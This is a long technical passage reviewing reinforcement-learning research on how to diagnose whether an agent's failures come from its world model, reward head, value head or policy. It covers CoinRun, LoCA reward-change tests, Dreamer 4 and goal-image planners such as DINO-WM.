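Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun experiments provide the clearest case of a value head that fails to predict what an agent does. Their agents had a value head and a policy head but no explicit world model or reward head, like the Crafter agent whose value head Naderi and colleagues read by editing scenes. The value head helped train the policy head but played no part in choosing actions.

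In 2022, Langosco and colleagues ran 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels through the value head, some with a coin in view and some without. Predicted value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also mapped which pixels most affected the output, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin.

To test whether the agent's goal was to reach the wall, as these results would suggest, the researchers built levels in which it could pass through the end wall. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it walked through and kept going right. In a typical episode, predicted value peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. An agent pursuing the states that its value head rated highest would have stopped there or come back.

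The value head had learned to favour the wall, and the policy head had learned to go right. Both coincided with collecting the coin during training, so training did not require the two heads to match in any other way. Langosco and colleagues add that an agent could pursue the wrong goal even if its value head had learned the right one.

Touching the coin ended every training level, so neither head was trained on what lay beyond the wall. Both were extrapolating, and we shouldn't expect their predictions to match. But an engineer needs a diagnosis precisely when an agent is in an unfamiliar situation, and here the value head's prediction was wrong every time.

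The policy head seems to have kept some response to coins, even though the value head showed none. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it, and their agents missed it less often. The researchers also found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to go for it, a remedy that required no diagnosis.

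Dreamer learns its latent state and value head differently, so a Dreamer agent may not misread the wall in the same way. But its parts are arranged in the same way. Dreamer's policy head also chooses actions without using the value head's output, so the two can conflict unnoticed. MuZero's search does use the value head's output, which might keep the agent at the wall, but only if the policy head's output leads the search to evaluate stopping.

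### A Dreamer agent that forgot how to act

Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, found such a split in DreamerV3. Nijjer trained the agent on four small grid-world tasks in turn and kept all of its past experience for the world model to train on. By the end of each of three runs, the agent failed SimpleCrossing, the task it had learned second, with average scores of 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25 against a pass mark of 0.6.

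Nijjer then checked the parts one at a time. The reward head still distinguished successful steps in SimpleCrossing from unrewarded ones as well as it had just after the agent learned the task. It also predicted no false rewards when the agent failed. The value head still gave high values to states from earlier tasks, and the agent could still predict when an episode would end. This agent belongs in the cell marked "behaviour unexplained" in the engineer's table for CoinRun.

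The next experiment showed that the other parts still held enough information to restore the skill. Nijjer retrained only the policy head, using rollouts and no new experience of the real task. Dreamer's usual training method failed in all three runs. A different method generated rollouts, scored them with the frozen reward and value heads, and trained the policy head to copy the best quarter. This worked all three times, with final scores of 0.85, 0.92 and 0.85.

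The experiment is unusually direct, though it covers only small tasks and three runs. The agent had the same world model, reward head and value head when it failed and when it succeeded. Only the policy head had changed, so an engineer couldn't have told the two agents apart by reading the other parts.

Nijjer also tried freezing the policy head after it had learned a task, to preserve what it had learned. When the world model then trained on another task without the old experience, the frozen head scored almost nothing on the original one. The latent code had changed, as in the example of the renumbered squares.

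### Changing the reward in one place

In these examples, the agent's parts have already stopped working together. A reward-change test checks whether they work together by changing the reward for one outcome and observing whether the agent behaves differently in other situations.

The idea comes from experiments on animals and people. In a classic version, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then pair the food with illness, away from the lever. If the rat later presses the lever less, even though pressing it has never produced food the rat disliked, it has combined a belief about what the lever does with a changed desire for the food. If it keeps pressing as much as before, it is acting out of habit.

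Nathaniel Daw and co-workers devised a related task for people in 2011. One choice usually leads to room A and occasionally to room B, and the other does the reverse. Suppose a player makes the choice that usually leads to room A, ends up in room B by chance, and wins a prize there. Someone acting on habit will repeat the choice because it led to a prize, while someone using a model of the task will switch because the other choice is more likely to lead to room B.

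Inspired by this work, van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, designed a reward-change test for artificial agents. LoCA stands for Local Change Adaptation. The environment has two goals at opposite ends, and the agent learns in three phases:

1. One goal is worth 4 and the other is worth 2. The agent trains everywhere until it has mastered the task.
2. The goal worth 4 drops to 1. The agent now starts every episode close to that goal, inside a zone it can't leave, so it sees the new reward but nothing else.
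3. The agent can start anywhere again, and the experimenters measure how long it takes to head for the goal worth 2.

From a starting point ten steps from each goal, with a discount of 0.97, the goals are worth $4 \times 0.97^{10} \approx 2.95$ and $2 \times 0.97^{10} \approx 1.47$ before the change. Afterwards, the changed goal is worth only 0.74. A planner with an accurate model would turn towards the other goal immediately, without first revisiting the starting point.

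Van Seijen and colleagues measured the delay as

$$\text{regret} = \sum_i (1 - f_i)\,\Delta$$

where $f_i$ is the fraction of test episodes that reach the better goal at check $i$, and $\Delta$ is the number of training steps between checks. If checks 1,000 steps apart give 0, 0.5 and then 1 every time, the regret is 1,500. An ideal planner scores 0.

The test used a small grid and Mountain Car, in which an underpowered cart has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The comparison methods, Sarsa and Q-learning, learn action values directly and have no world model.

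| Environment | Method | Regret (thousands of steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | World model, replanning everywhere | 0 |
| Grid | The same, learning at a tenth of the speed | 0 |
| Grid | World model, updating only the current state's value | 1.72 |
| Grid | Sarsa | 14.92 |
| Grid | Q-learning | 39.52 |
| Mountain Car | MuZero, best settings | 2.24 |
| Mountain Car | Sarsa | 7.30 |

MuZero adapted much faster than Sarsa but still fell well short of ideal, even though the task was far simpler than the games it had mastered. PlaNet has no score because it couldn't learn Mountain Car.

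MuZero's regret depended heavily on the noise added at the root of its search. With the same rollout length in training, regret was 5.93 at the lowest noise setting, 2.24 at the next and 4.35 at a higher one. A moderate amount of noise may have helped by making the search depend less on the old policy, though it also changed what the agent experienced. Doubling the number of simulations made no substantial difference.

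### Four reasons for failing

*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* simplified the test in 2022. An agent now passes if it gets close to the best possible return from starting points all over the environment during the second phase, while it is still training only near the changed goal. PlaNet and DreamerV2 both failed on a version of Reacher, the simulated two-joint arm. The paper identifies four causes of failure.

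If the value head learns only from states the agent visits, values elsewhere stay out of date. A five-step search from the starting point, which is ten steps from each goal, stops before the zone the agent has been revisiting, at a state where the value head still gives $4 \times 0.97^5 \approx 3.43$. Discounted back to the start, this is 2.95, so the agent heads for the changed goal even though its reward head correctly predicts 1 there. A search that reached the goal would get 0.74. MuZero's value targets have this limitation, and the researchers believe it partly explains MuZero's result.

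**The model's predictions depend on the old policy.** A two-step model predicts where the agent will be two steps after an action, assuming the agent chooses the second step as usual. If the agent usually heads for the goal that has now lost its value, the model predicts that a step the other way will lead back to where the agent started. In the 2020 grid experiments, regret rose from 1.68 with a one-step model to 24.87 with a two-step model and 34.77 with a five-step model. In 2022, agents with a two-step model mostly wandered back and forth. They earned less than Sarsa, which still walked to the old goal and collected its reward of 1.

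Agents like Dreamer train on a replay buffer, a store of past experience. If the buffer is large, it still holds many records from before the change, when the goal's reward was 4. The reward head then learns to predict a value between the old reward and the new one.

Emptying the buffer removes the outdated rewards, but also the records of every other region. A neural network that trains on only one region tends to forget what it learned about the others (catastrophic forgetting).

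The reward head's predictions show the effects of the last two causes. The researchers mapped the reward that DreamerV2 predicted at each position of the arm. With the full buffer, the model overestimated the reward at the changed goal. When they emptied the buffer between phases and refilled it with 50 episodes of random behaviour, the model predicted the reward at the changed goal correctly but was completely wrong about the rest of the environment.

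### Later tests

In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) got both PlaNet and DreamerV2 to pass the Reacher test by changing only what the agents forget. When a new observation arrives and the buffer already holds enough records of similar states, their method drops the oldest of those records. For these two agents, this excludes outdated rewards from training but keeps the rest of the sequence for learning how the arm moves.

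In the new reward maps, DreamerV2 with an ordinary large buffer predicted a reward of about 2.5 for the changed goal, which was worth 1. With a small buffer, it predicted about 1 but had forgotten the goal worth 2. With local forgetting, it predicted the changed goal's reward correctly and stayed accurate enough elsewhere to choose the better goal. The arm needs only about 25 actions to reach a goal, and the researchers caution that tasks with longer horizons might also require better planning.

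*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) gave PlaNet and Dreamer separate reward heads for different regions. When the agent receives an unexpected reward, it identifies which region the reward belongs to, discards the old records for that region and retrains only that reward head, with the rest of the world model frozen. Ordinary PlaNet and Dreamer failed again, but the modified agents passed and adapted faster than agents with local forgetting. They also passed when rewards were noisy and when the zone around the changed goal became slippery.

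The researchers let the agent update one small part of its model using experience from one small region, and its behaviour changed across the whole environment. This is good evidence that a reward head can control behaviour, but the behaviour changed only after further training on the model's predictions. The method also sorts states by reward, which suits a test with two rewarding regions particularly well.

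DreamerV3 can have similar trouble with old experience when the dynamics change instead of the reward. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, trained it to make a simulated robot walk, then doubled gravity or halved the strength of the motors. These are the average returns over three runs, between 30,000 and 90,000 frames after the change.

| Response to the change | Gravity doubled | Motors at half strength |
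|---|---|---|
| Keep training on all past experience | 256 | 173 |
| Discard old experience, keep the networks | 459 | 467 |
| Keep old experience, restart the dynamics model | 441 | 440 |

Old data isn't always harmful. When Yang raised gravity by only 50%, the agent that kept all its experience recovered to a return of about 900, while the one that discarded its old experience levelled off at about 716.

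LoCA covers a narrow kind of change. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) describes it as a test of whether an agent can revise outdated predictions without losing those that remain valid. The paper concludes from the 2022 results that learning a model and planning with it aren't enough to give an agent this ability. It also stresses that testing a single local change in reward, with the environment reset after each episode, provides little evidence about an agent that has to keep learning indefinitely.

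### Slow learning or mixed-up parts?

Neither of the two natural explanations for a failed reward-change test fits all the evidence. The first is that the agent has no separate beliefs and desires, because an agent that had them should be able to combine an old belief about the route with a new desire about the destination. The second is that the agent is just slow and would pass the test with more practice.

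Slow learning can't be the general explanation, because van Seijen and colleagues designed the test to ignore learning speed. Each of the first two phases lasts until the agent has learned what it can, and the grid agent that learned at a tenth of the usual speed still scored a perfect 0. More training can even reduce performance. In Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues' grid-world experiments, some agents with large buffers came close to the best return in the second phase, then got worse as new records replaced old ones.

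The failures of PlaNet and DreamerV2 don't show that their parts are mixed together either. Local forgetting changed only the data, not the networks, and both agents then passed. The failures also fit the reward maps. An agent that predicts a reward of 2.5 for one goal and 2 for the other should go to the first, and an agent that has forgotten the second goal has no reason to seek it. An engineer who read DreamerV2's reward head could have predicted roughly what the agent would do. The match may not be exact, since Alver and colleagues found that ordinary Dreamer's predictions were wrong at both goals.

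MuZero's failure weakens the argument more. If the researchers are right about its cause, it resembles the case of the worn button, where the world model and the reward head were both correct but the value head was out of date. Models that assume the old policy are also a problem because the agent's former goal has shaped their predictions about where its actions lead.

The timing of an inspection matters because Dreamer's policy head learns about a new reward only through further training. Until then, the reward head is up to date but the agent still acts on the old reward. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) measured this kind of lag in a robot that learns its reward from demonstrations. While the learned reward was changing, the policy fell behind the best plan under the current reward, and faster changes widened the gap. Early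 in training, the planner's success rate was about 30 percentage points higher than the policy's. After the reward settled, the policy did better than the planner.

The result also suggests that, for an agent with a policy head, the premise is most likely to hold when the reward has been stable for a long time, because the policy has had time to catch up with the other parts. If the reward has changed recently, an engineer would do better to read the policy head as well.

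Passing the test shows that information about one region affected the agent's behaviour everywhere else, which is hard to achieve without some kind of world model. But the test measures only behaviour, so an engineer can't tell from a pass which part of the agent holds the model or whether anyone could read it.

### Predicting actions from plans

If an agent plans before it acts, an engineer can read the plan instead of reading the world model and value head separately. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) tested this on Sokoban in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained a separate network to predict an agent's next five actions, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right. For MuZero, the network was right 40% of the time when given only the current state and action, and 87% of the time when also given the search's most-visited rollout.

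Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable because MuZero searches again after every move, and its plan may change. Access to internal activations helped only moderately for two agents without an explicit planner.

Chung and colleagues replaced MuZero's usual world model with one that also learns to predict the raw state of the game, so the plans included pictures of the board, which an ordinary MuZero's plans wouldn't. This helped with another test, in which the network had to predict whether the agent would step on a blue square that had no effect on the reward. The plans improved those predictions too, but the activations of the agents without planners didn't.

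An agent's plan can predict its actions even when the plan rests on false predictions about the world. The researchers weakened the world models in three ways: they made them smaller, added random failures to the agent's moves, or blurred its position. The small model sometimes predicted that the agent could push a box through a wall. These changes generally harmed action predictions less when the predictions were based on the agent's plan than when they came from running its policy inside the faulty model. With an accurate model, though, running the policy worked better than reading MuZero's plans.

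These results support a weaker premise than the argument needs. The most visited rollout depends on the world model, the reward head, the value head and the policy head together, so a reader can use it to predict what MuZero is about to do without learning whether a belief or a desire is responsible. The plan may not even cause the actions it predicts. Hamrick and colleagues found that search at test time added little in Sokoban, which suggests that the policy head would often have produced good moves without it.

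Dreamer doesn't plan when it acts, but an engineer could run its policy head inside its world model to see where the agent would go. In the CoinRun example, this rollout might show that the agent would run past the ledge to the wall, before it took a step in the actual game. To find out why, the engineer would have to examine the policy head.

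## Designs that keep the world model apart from the task

An agent's goal can influence its world model through reward gradients, losses that depend on value, and the experience that a goal-seeking policy collects. Designers can block some of these routes by training the world model before introducing any reward, freezing it before training the value head, or leaving the goal out until the agent plans.

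### Dreamer 4, phase by phase

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*) trained Dreamer 4 in three phases to play *Minecraft* from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without letting it practise in the game.

Pretraining involves no tasks or rewards. A network called the tokenizer learns to compress each video frame into a latent state from which it can rebuild the frame. A transformer then learns to predict the next latent state from the earlier ones and the player's actions.

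Finetuning introduces 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a stone pickaxe. A policy head learns to imitate players who accomplished the task, and a reward head learns to predict when the task's reward arrives. The tokenizer stays fixed, but the transformer keeps training to predict video and support the two heads.

In the last phase, the agent learns from rollouts that the transformer generates and the reward head scores. Only the policy head and a new value head change. A penalty keeps the policy head close to its finetuned version, which is frozen, so that the agent's play doesn't differ too much from how people play.

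Because the transformer is frozen before the value head exists, the world model can't adapt to the value head. The value head still copies the world model's mistakes, as in earlier versions of Dreamer.

The finished agent obtained diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long episodes and was the first to do so from recordings alone. It crafted an iron pickaxe in 29.0% of episodes, up from 16.9% before the rollout phase, when it never found a diamond. The transformer was the same both times, so the improvement came from the heads. Hafner and colleagues report that training the whole transformer during the rollout phase helps only slightly more, which suggests that freezing it then loses little performance.

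### The one-way attention rule

A transformer processes a list of vectors, called tokens, and updates each one using information from the others. This step is called attention, and designers can block it between chosen tokens. In Dreamer 4, the token that carries the task can read all the others, but none of them can read it. In simplified form, the transformer computes

$$\hat z_{t+1} = f_\theta(z_{\le t},\, a_{\le t}) \qquad\qquad h_t = g_\theta(z_{\le t},\, a_{<t},\, q)$$

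where $z$ stands for latent states, $a$ for actions and $q$ for the task. The heads read $h_t$ to predict actions, rewards and values. The predicted next state $\hat z_{t+1}$ doesn't depend on $q$. If an engineer changes the task from mining a log to mining a diamond, and keeps the frames, the actions and the random noise the same, the predicted frame will be identical.

Without this rule, the world model could learn to predict a diamond merely because the agent had been told to find one, since recordings labelled with the diamond task tend to end with a diamond. The agent would then expect to get whatever it was trying to get. With the rule, the current task can change a predicted future only by changing the agent's actions.

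### Influence through weights and data

Both formulas use the weights $\theta$. The rule stops the current task from altering a forecast, but during finetuning, errors in predicted rewards and actions change the same weights that predict video, so the set of training tasks can still shape what the transformer represents. In their reproduction of Dreamer 4, Hansen and Wang found that reward gradients had no significant effect on prediction quality, but Dreamer 4 also learns to imitate players during finetuning.

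The choice of recordings can also bias a world model toward optimism, even if its loss doesn't include reward. In Dreamer 4's later training, half of the sequences come from clips in which a player accomplished one of the tasks, and the other half are a uniform sample. Hafner and colleagues train the dynamics only on the uniform half, to avoid making the predictions too optimistic. Suppose breaking a certain rock reveals a diamond 1% of the time, but always does so in the clips chosen for success. If the model's examples of breaking the rock came equally from both halves, it would learn a probability of $0.5\times 0.01 + 0.5\times 1 \approx 0.51$.

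Uniform sampling removes this bias but can't supply what players never recorded. A model trained without video of *Minecraft*'s Nether and End, two regions that look very different from the ordinary world, generated them poorly. When Hafner and colleagues included the video but withheld the players' actions there, the model gained 76% to 80% as much accuracy as it did from having all the actions. Video without recorded actions can therefore fill some of the gaps, whatever the people in it were trying to do.

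### Exploring before the reward arrives

*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) describes Plan2Explore, an agent that collects its own data by seeking novelty. It trains five small models to predict an encoding of the next image and uses the variance of their predictions as its reward. The models disagree where the agent has little experience, so it explores there. With enough data, their predictions converge on the same average even if the outcome is random, so the agent doesn't keep returning to a noisy screen forever.

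After exploration, the researchers supply a reward function and use it to label the stored experience. They then train a reward head on the labels, and new policy and value heads on rollouts. Without collecting any new experience for the task, Plan2Explore performed nearly as well across 20 simulated control tasks as a Dreamer agent that had received rewards throughout.

A world model trained on data collected for one task can transfer poorly to others. Sekar and colleagues took a Dreamer agent that had only collected data while learning to make a simulated cheetah run forward, and used its world model to train for running backward and for flipping in either direction. It did about as badly as a model trained on random behaviour, while Plan2Explore did well on all of these tasks. The data probably explains part of the gap, because a cheetah learning to run forward seldom runs backward, but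 Dreamer's model had also trained with rewards.

### Supplying the goal at planning time

Some designs have no reward head or value head at all. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, used an image encoder that other researchers had already trained on ordinary pictures. They froze it and trained a transformer on recorded behaviour to predict the encoding of the next frame. To set a task, a person supplies a picture of the desired result. The planner then searches for actions that minimise

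$$C = \|\hat z_T - z_g\|^2$$

where $\hat z_T$ is the predicted final latent state and $z_g$ is the encoding of the goal picture. A separately trained decoder turns predictions into images without affecting the planner.

Zhou and colleagues compared DINO-WM with other world models trained on the same recordings without rewards. These are the success rates.

| World model | Maze | Wall with a door | Robot arm reaching | Pushing a block |
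|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 98% | 96% | 92% | 90% |
| DreamerV3 | 100% | 100% | 64% | 30% |
| TD-MPC2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

They attribute TD-MPC2's failure to the lack of a reward signal, which it needs to learn a useful latent state. Removing the goal from an existing design can therefore leave a world model that doesn't depend on the task but is useless for planning.

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach to real robots. They trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, froze it, and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The predictor received no information about what the robot had been trying to do or whether it had succeeded. On robot arms in two labs that were absent from the recordings, the system picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and a box in 65%.

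With these planners, an engineer doesn't need to interpret a reward head to learn the goal, because a person chose the picture. But the picture may not match what the person wants. It shows a position for the robot's hand as well as the cup, and the planner tries to match both. If one plan puts the cup in place but leaves the hand 5 units off, and another puts the hand in place but leaves the cup 4 units off, a planner that adds up the distances will choose the second.

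Distance to a final picture also gives little information about the steps in between. For moving objects, Assran and colleagues gave the robot three pictures in turn: the object in its grip, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The experimenters used their knowledge of how to do the task to choose these pictures, which provide some of the guidance a value head would otherwise give.

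In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reversed the goal of a planner that had learned to move a dot between two rooms. The planner normally chose actions that reduced the distance to a target. They reversed the sign of the cost, made a pursuer's position the target, and changed nothing else. The dot then fled, and stayed further from the pursuer than an agent using the best rival method did. The same learned dynamics served two opposite goals, so they can't have been tied to either one.

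### Successor features

Successor features divide an agent's value estimates into a part for the goal and a part for everything else. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features $\phi$, such as the number of coins and mushrooms collected at a step. The agent learns how much of each feature to expect, after discounting, if it takes action $a$ and then follows its policy:

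$$r = \phi\cdot \mathbf{w} \qquad\quad \psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi_t\Big] \qquad\quad Q^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a)\cdot \mathbf{w}$$

The weights $\mathbf{w}$ set how much each feature is worth, and the successor features $\psi$ give how much of each feature a policy is expected to collect. Suppose an agent has stored two policies, one that goes right and expects 6 coins and 1 mushroom, and one that goes left and expects 2 coins and 3 mushrooms. If only coins count, going right is worth 6 and going left is worth 2, so the agent goes right. If the weights then change so that only mushrooms count, the values become 1 and 3, and the agent can immediately switch to going left without retraining.

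The weights are about as easy to read as a desire could be, if someone has labelled the features. The successor features are harder to treat as beliefs about the world. *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that the order in which rewards arrive depends on the policy as well as the environment. If the expected number of coins falls from 6 to 3, half the coins may be gone, or the policy may now stop halfway. The agent also has no estimate of what it would collect by climbing all the way up if none of its stored policies does that. Its earlier goals determined which policies it stored, and therefore which predictions it can make.

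*Successor Feature Representations* (2021) adds that the weighted sum limits which rewards the agent can use. For instance, a reward for picking up a coin while holding a mushroom isn't a weighted sum of the coin and mushroom counts. The designers could add a feature for that combination, but they would have to think of it before training the predictions.

### Freezing a world model after value has shaped it

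Freezing a world model doesn't make its predictions independent of the task if the task's rewards were already used to train it. *DexWAC* (Liu, Zhou et al., 2026) describes a system for robots with dexterous hands. The system's world model is frozen while the policy and value heads learn from rollouts, as in Dreamer 4. But in the two earlier stages, value and reward losses train the same network that predicts images.

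Liu and colleagues deliberately mix the world model with the task by including a value head in pretraining. Removing it lowered success on eight simulated tasks from 68.00% to 60.75%. They suggest that learning value helps the network distinguish small differences in contact and position that decide whether a grasp works. Some of the gap could be noise, since the full system averaged 65.50% in their main comparison. On a broader set of 50 tasks, removing the value head lowered success by less than one percentage point.

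The designs compare as follows.

| Design | When the goal enters | How goals can still shape predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer 4 | Finetuning, after video pretraining | Shared weights and the choice of recordings |
| Plan2Explore | After exploration | The search for novelty chooses the data |
| DINO-WM, V-JEPA 2 and Sobal and colleagues' planner | When the agent plans | The choice of recordings |
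| Successor features | When someone sets the weights | Predictions assume policies learned for earlier goals |
| DexWAC | At the start of pretraining | Value and reward losses train the shared network |

### Swapping one part at a time

If the parts are reasonably separate, an engineer can test a diagnosis by replacing one and holding the other fixed. For example, an engineer could do this with the CoinRun agent that runs past the ledge to the bare wall if it were built like Dreamer 4.

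To test the reward head, the engineer trains a new one on the frozen transformer's outputs, using labelled screens that show coins and walls separately. Installing the new head won't change the agent's behaviour, because the policy head chooses the actions. So the engineer repeats the rollout phase from the same starting point, once with the new reward head and once with the old one as a control. If the control agent runs to the wall and the other takes the coin, the old reward head was at fault, and the unchanged world model was good enough for finding the coin.

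If both agents run to the wall, the world model may be wrong or the policy training may have failed. Nijjer found that Dreamer's usual training couldn't restore a lost skill even when the other parts contained enough information to do so. The penalty for departing from human play could also make the policy training fail if the recorded players always ran right. To check, the engineer can feed the world model a sequence of actions that reaches the ledge and read the new head's predicted reward. A high reward would suggest that the policy training failed, while a low one would mean that the rollout had lost the coin or that the new head had failed to recognise it. Decoding the rollout might show which.

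The reverse swap keeps the reward head and replaces the transformer with one trained on levels where coins appear in many places. This is harder because the new transformer will encode scenes differently, so the old reward head won't work on its outputs. The engineer would have to train a copy of the head to reproduce the old predictions from the new outputs. The screens used to train the copy must show coins and walls apart. Otherwise, the copy might respond to coins where the original responded to walls, and the swap would change the goal without anyone noticing.

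The comparison of world models in DINO-WM has a similar weakness. The planner used the same goal images with every model, but it measured distance to them in each model's own latent space. Replacing the world model therefore also changed how the planner scored success.

The two swaps have four possible outcomes if the copying works, the replacement parts are accurate, and the control agent still runs to the wall.

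| New reward head, old world model | Old reward head, new world model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the coin | Runs to the wall | Wrong goal |
| Runs to the wall | Takes the coin | False belief |
| Runs to the wall | Runs to the wall | Both parts are wrong, or the fault is elsewhere |
| Takes the coin | Takes the coin | The failure needed both errors |

When neither swap helps, the engineer can replace both parts at once. If the agent then takes the coin, each part had an error that was enough to cause the failure on its own. If it still runs to the wall, the policy training is the most likely cause.

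The last row can arise from two small errors. Suppose the old reward head predicts 10 for the coin and 9.5 for the wall, and the old world model gives a 90% chance of reaching the ledge when the true chance is 100%. Ignoring delay, the agent values the coin at 9 and the wall at 9.5. Correcting the world model raises the coin's value to 10, and correcting the reward head lowers the wall's value to 0. Either correction alone makes the coin worth more than the wall, so blaming only the agent's beliefs or only its goal would be misleading.

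A reward-change test alters the environment and leaves the agent to learn about the change, whereas a swap alters the agent directly. A swap can show which part of the agent is responsible for a result even when nobody can interpret the latent state. However, each combination requires another round of training, and preferably several, because a single run could succeed or fail by chance.

### Costs and objections

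A world model trained without a task must spread its capacity over everything in the recordings. Dreamer 4 has 2 billion parameters, and Hafner and colleagues used between 256 and 1,024 specialised chips to train their models. Yet Dreamer 4 still sometimes blurs or changes the items in the player's inventory, which take up little of the screen but determine what the player can make. Such errors are the practical case for value equivalence, and the drop in DexWAC's performance without a value head supports it.

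Planning from scratch is also slow. Assran and colleagues' robot needed 16 seconds to choose each action, and Sobal and colleagues found their planner about 100 times slower to evaluate than methods that learn a policy directly. With plentiful, good recordings, the planner succeeded 80% of the time, while those methods scored between 86% and 100%. The separate model was an advantage when conditions changed: after training on only five maze layouts, the planner performed far better on unfamiliar ones than the other methods did.

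A reward head can still learn the wrong goal when the world model is kept separate from the task. The world model can learn from any video, but the reward head needs examples labelled with rewards, which are usually much scarcer. If every labelled level has a coin beside the wall, a reward head can respond to either, however well the world model distinguishes them. Training on rollouts may then make matters worse, because it pushes the policy head toward whatever the reward head overrates, including scenes unlike any labelled example.

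The failure should at least be easier to diagnose. Pretraining on varied video could teach the world model to encode coins and walls separately without more reward labels. The engineer's original check on the reward head would then work.

Nobody can state a goal that depends on a distinction the world model never learned. If an encoder gives the same latent state to a screen with a coin and a screen without one, the distance between them is zero, so a planner given a picture of the screen after the coin is collected would count the task as done before it started. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that what their system can do is limited by what its encoder represents, and note that people would often find it more natural to state goals in words.

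Dreamer 4 takes its goals as task labels, which have no meaning outside the network that learned them. To get a diamond, it also needs a list of 25 prompts written by its designers, starting with ten logs and going on to planks, tools and a furnace, so the order of the steps comes partly from the list. An engineer asking why the agent stopped after making an iron pickaxe should check which prompt was active before looking for a false belief or a wrong goal in the network.
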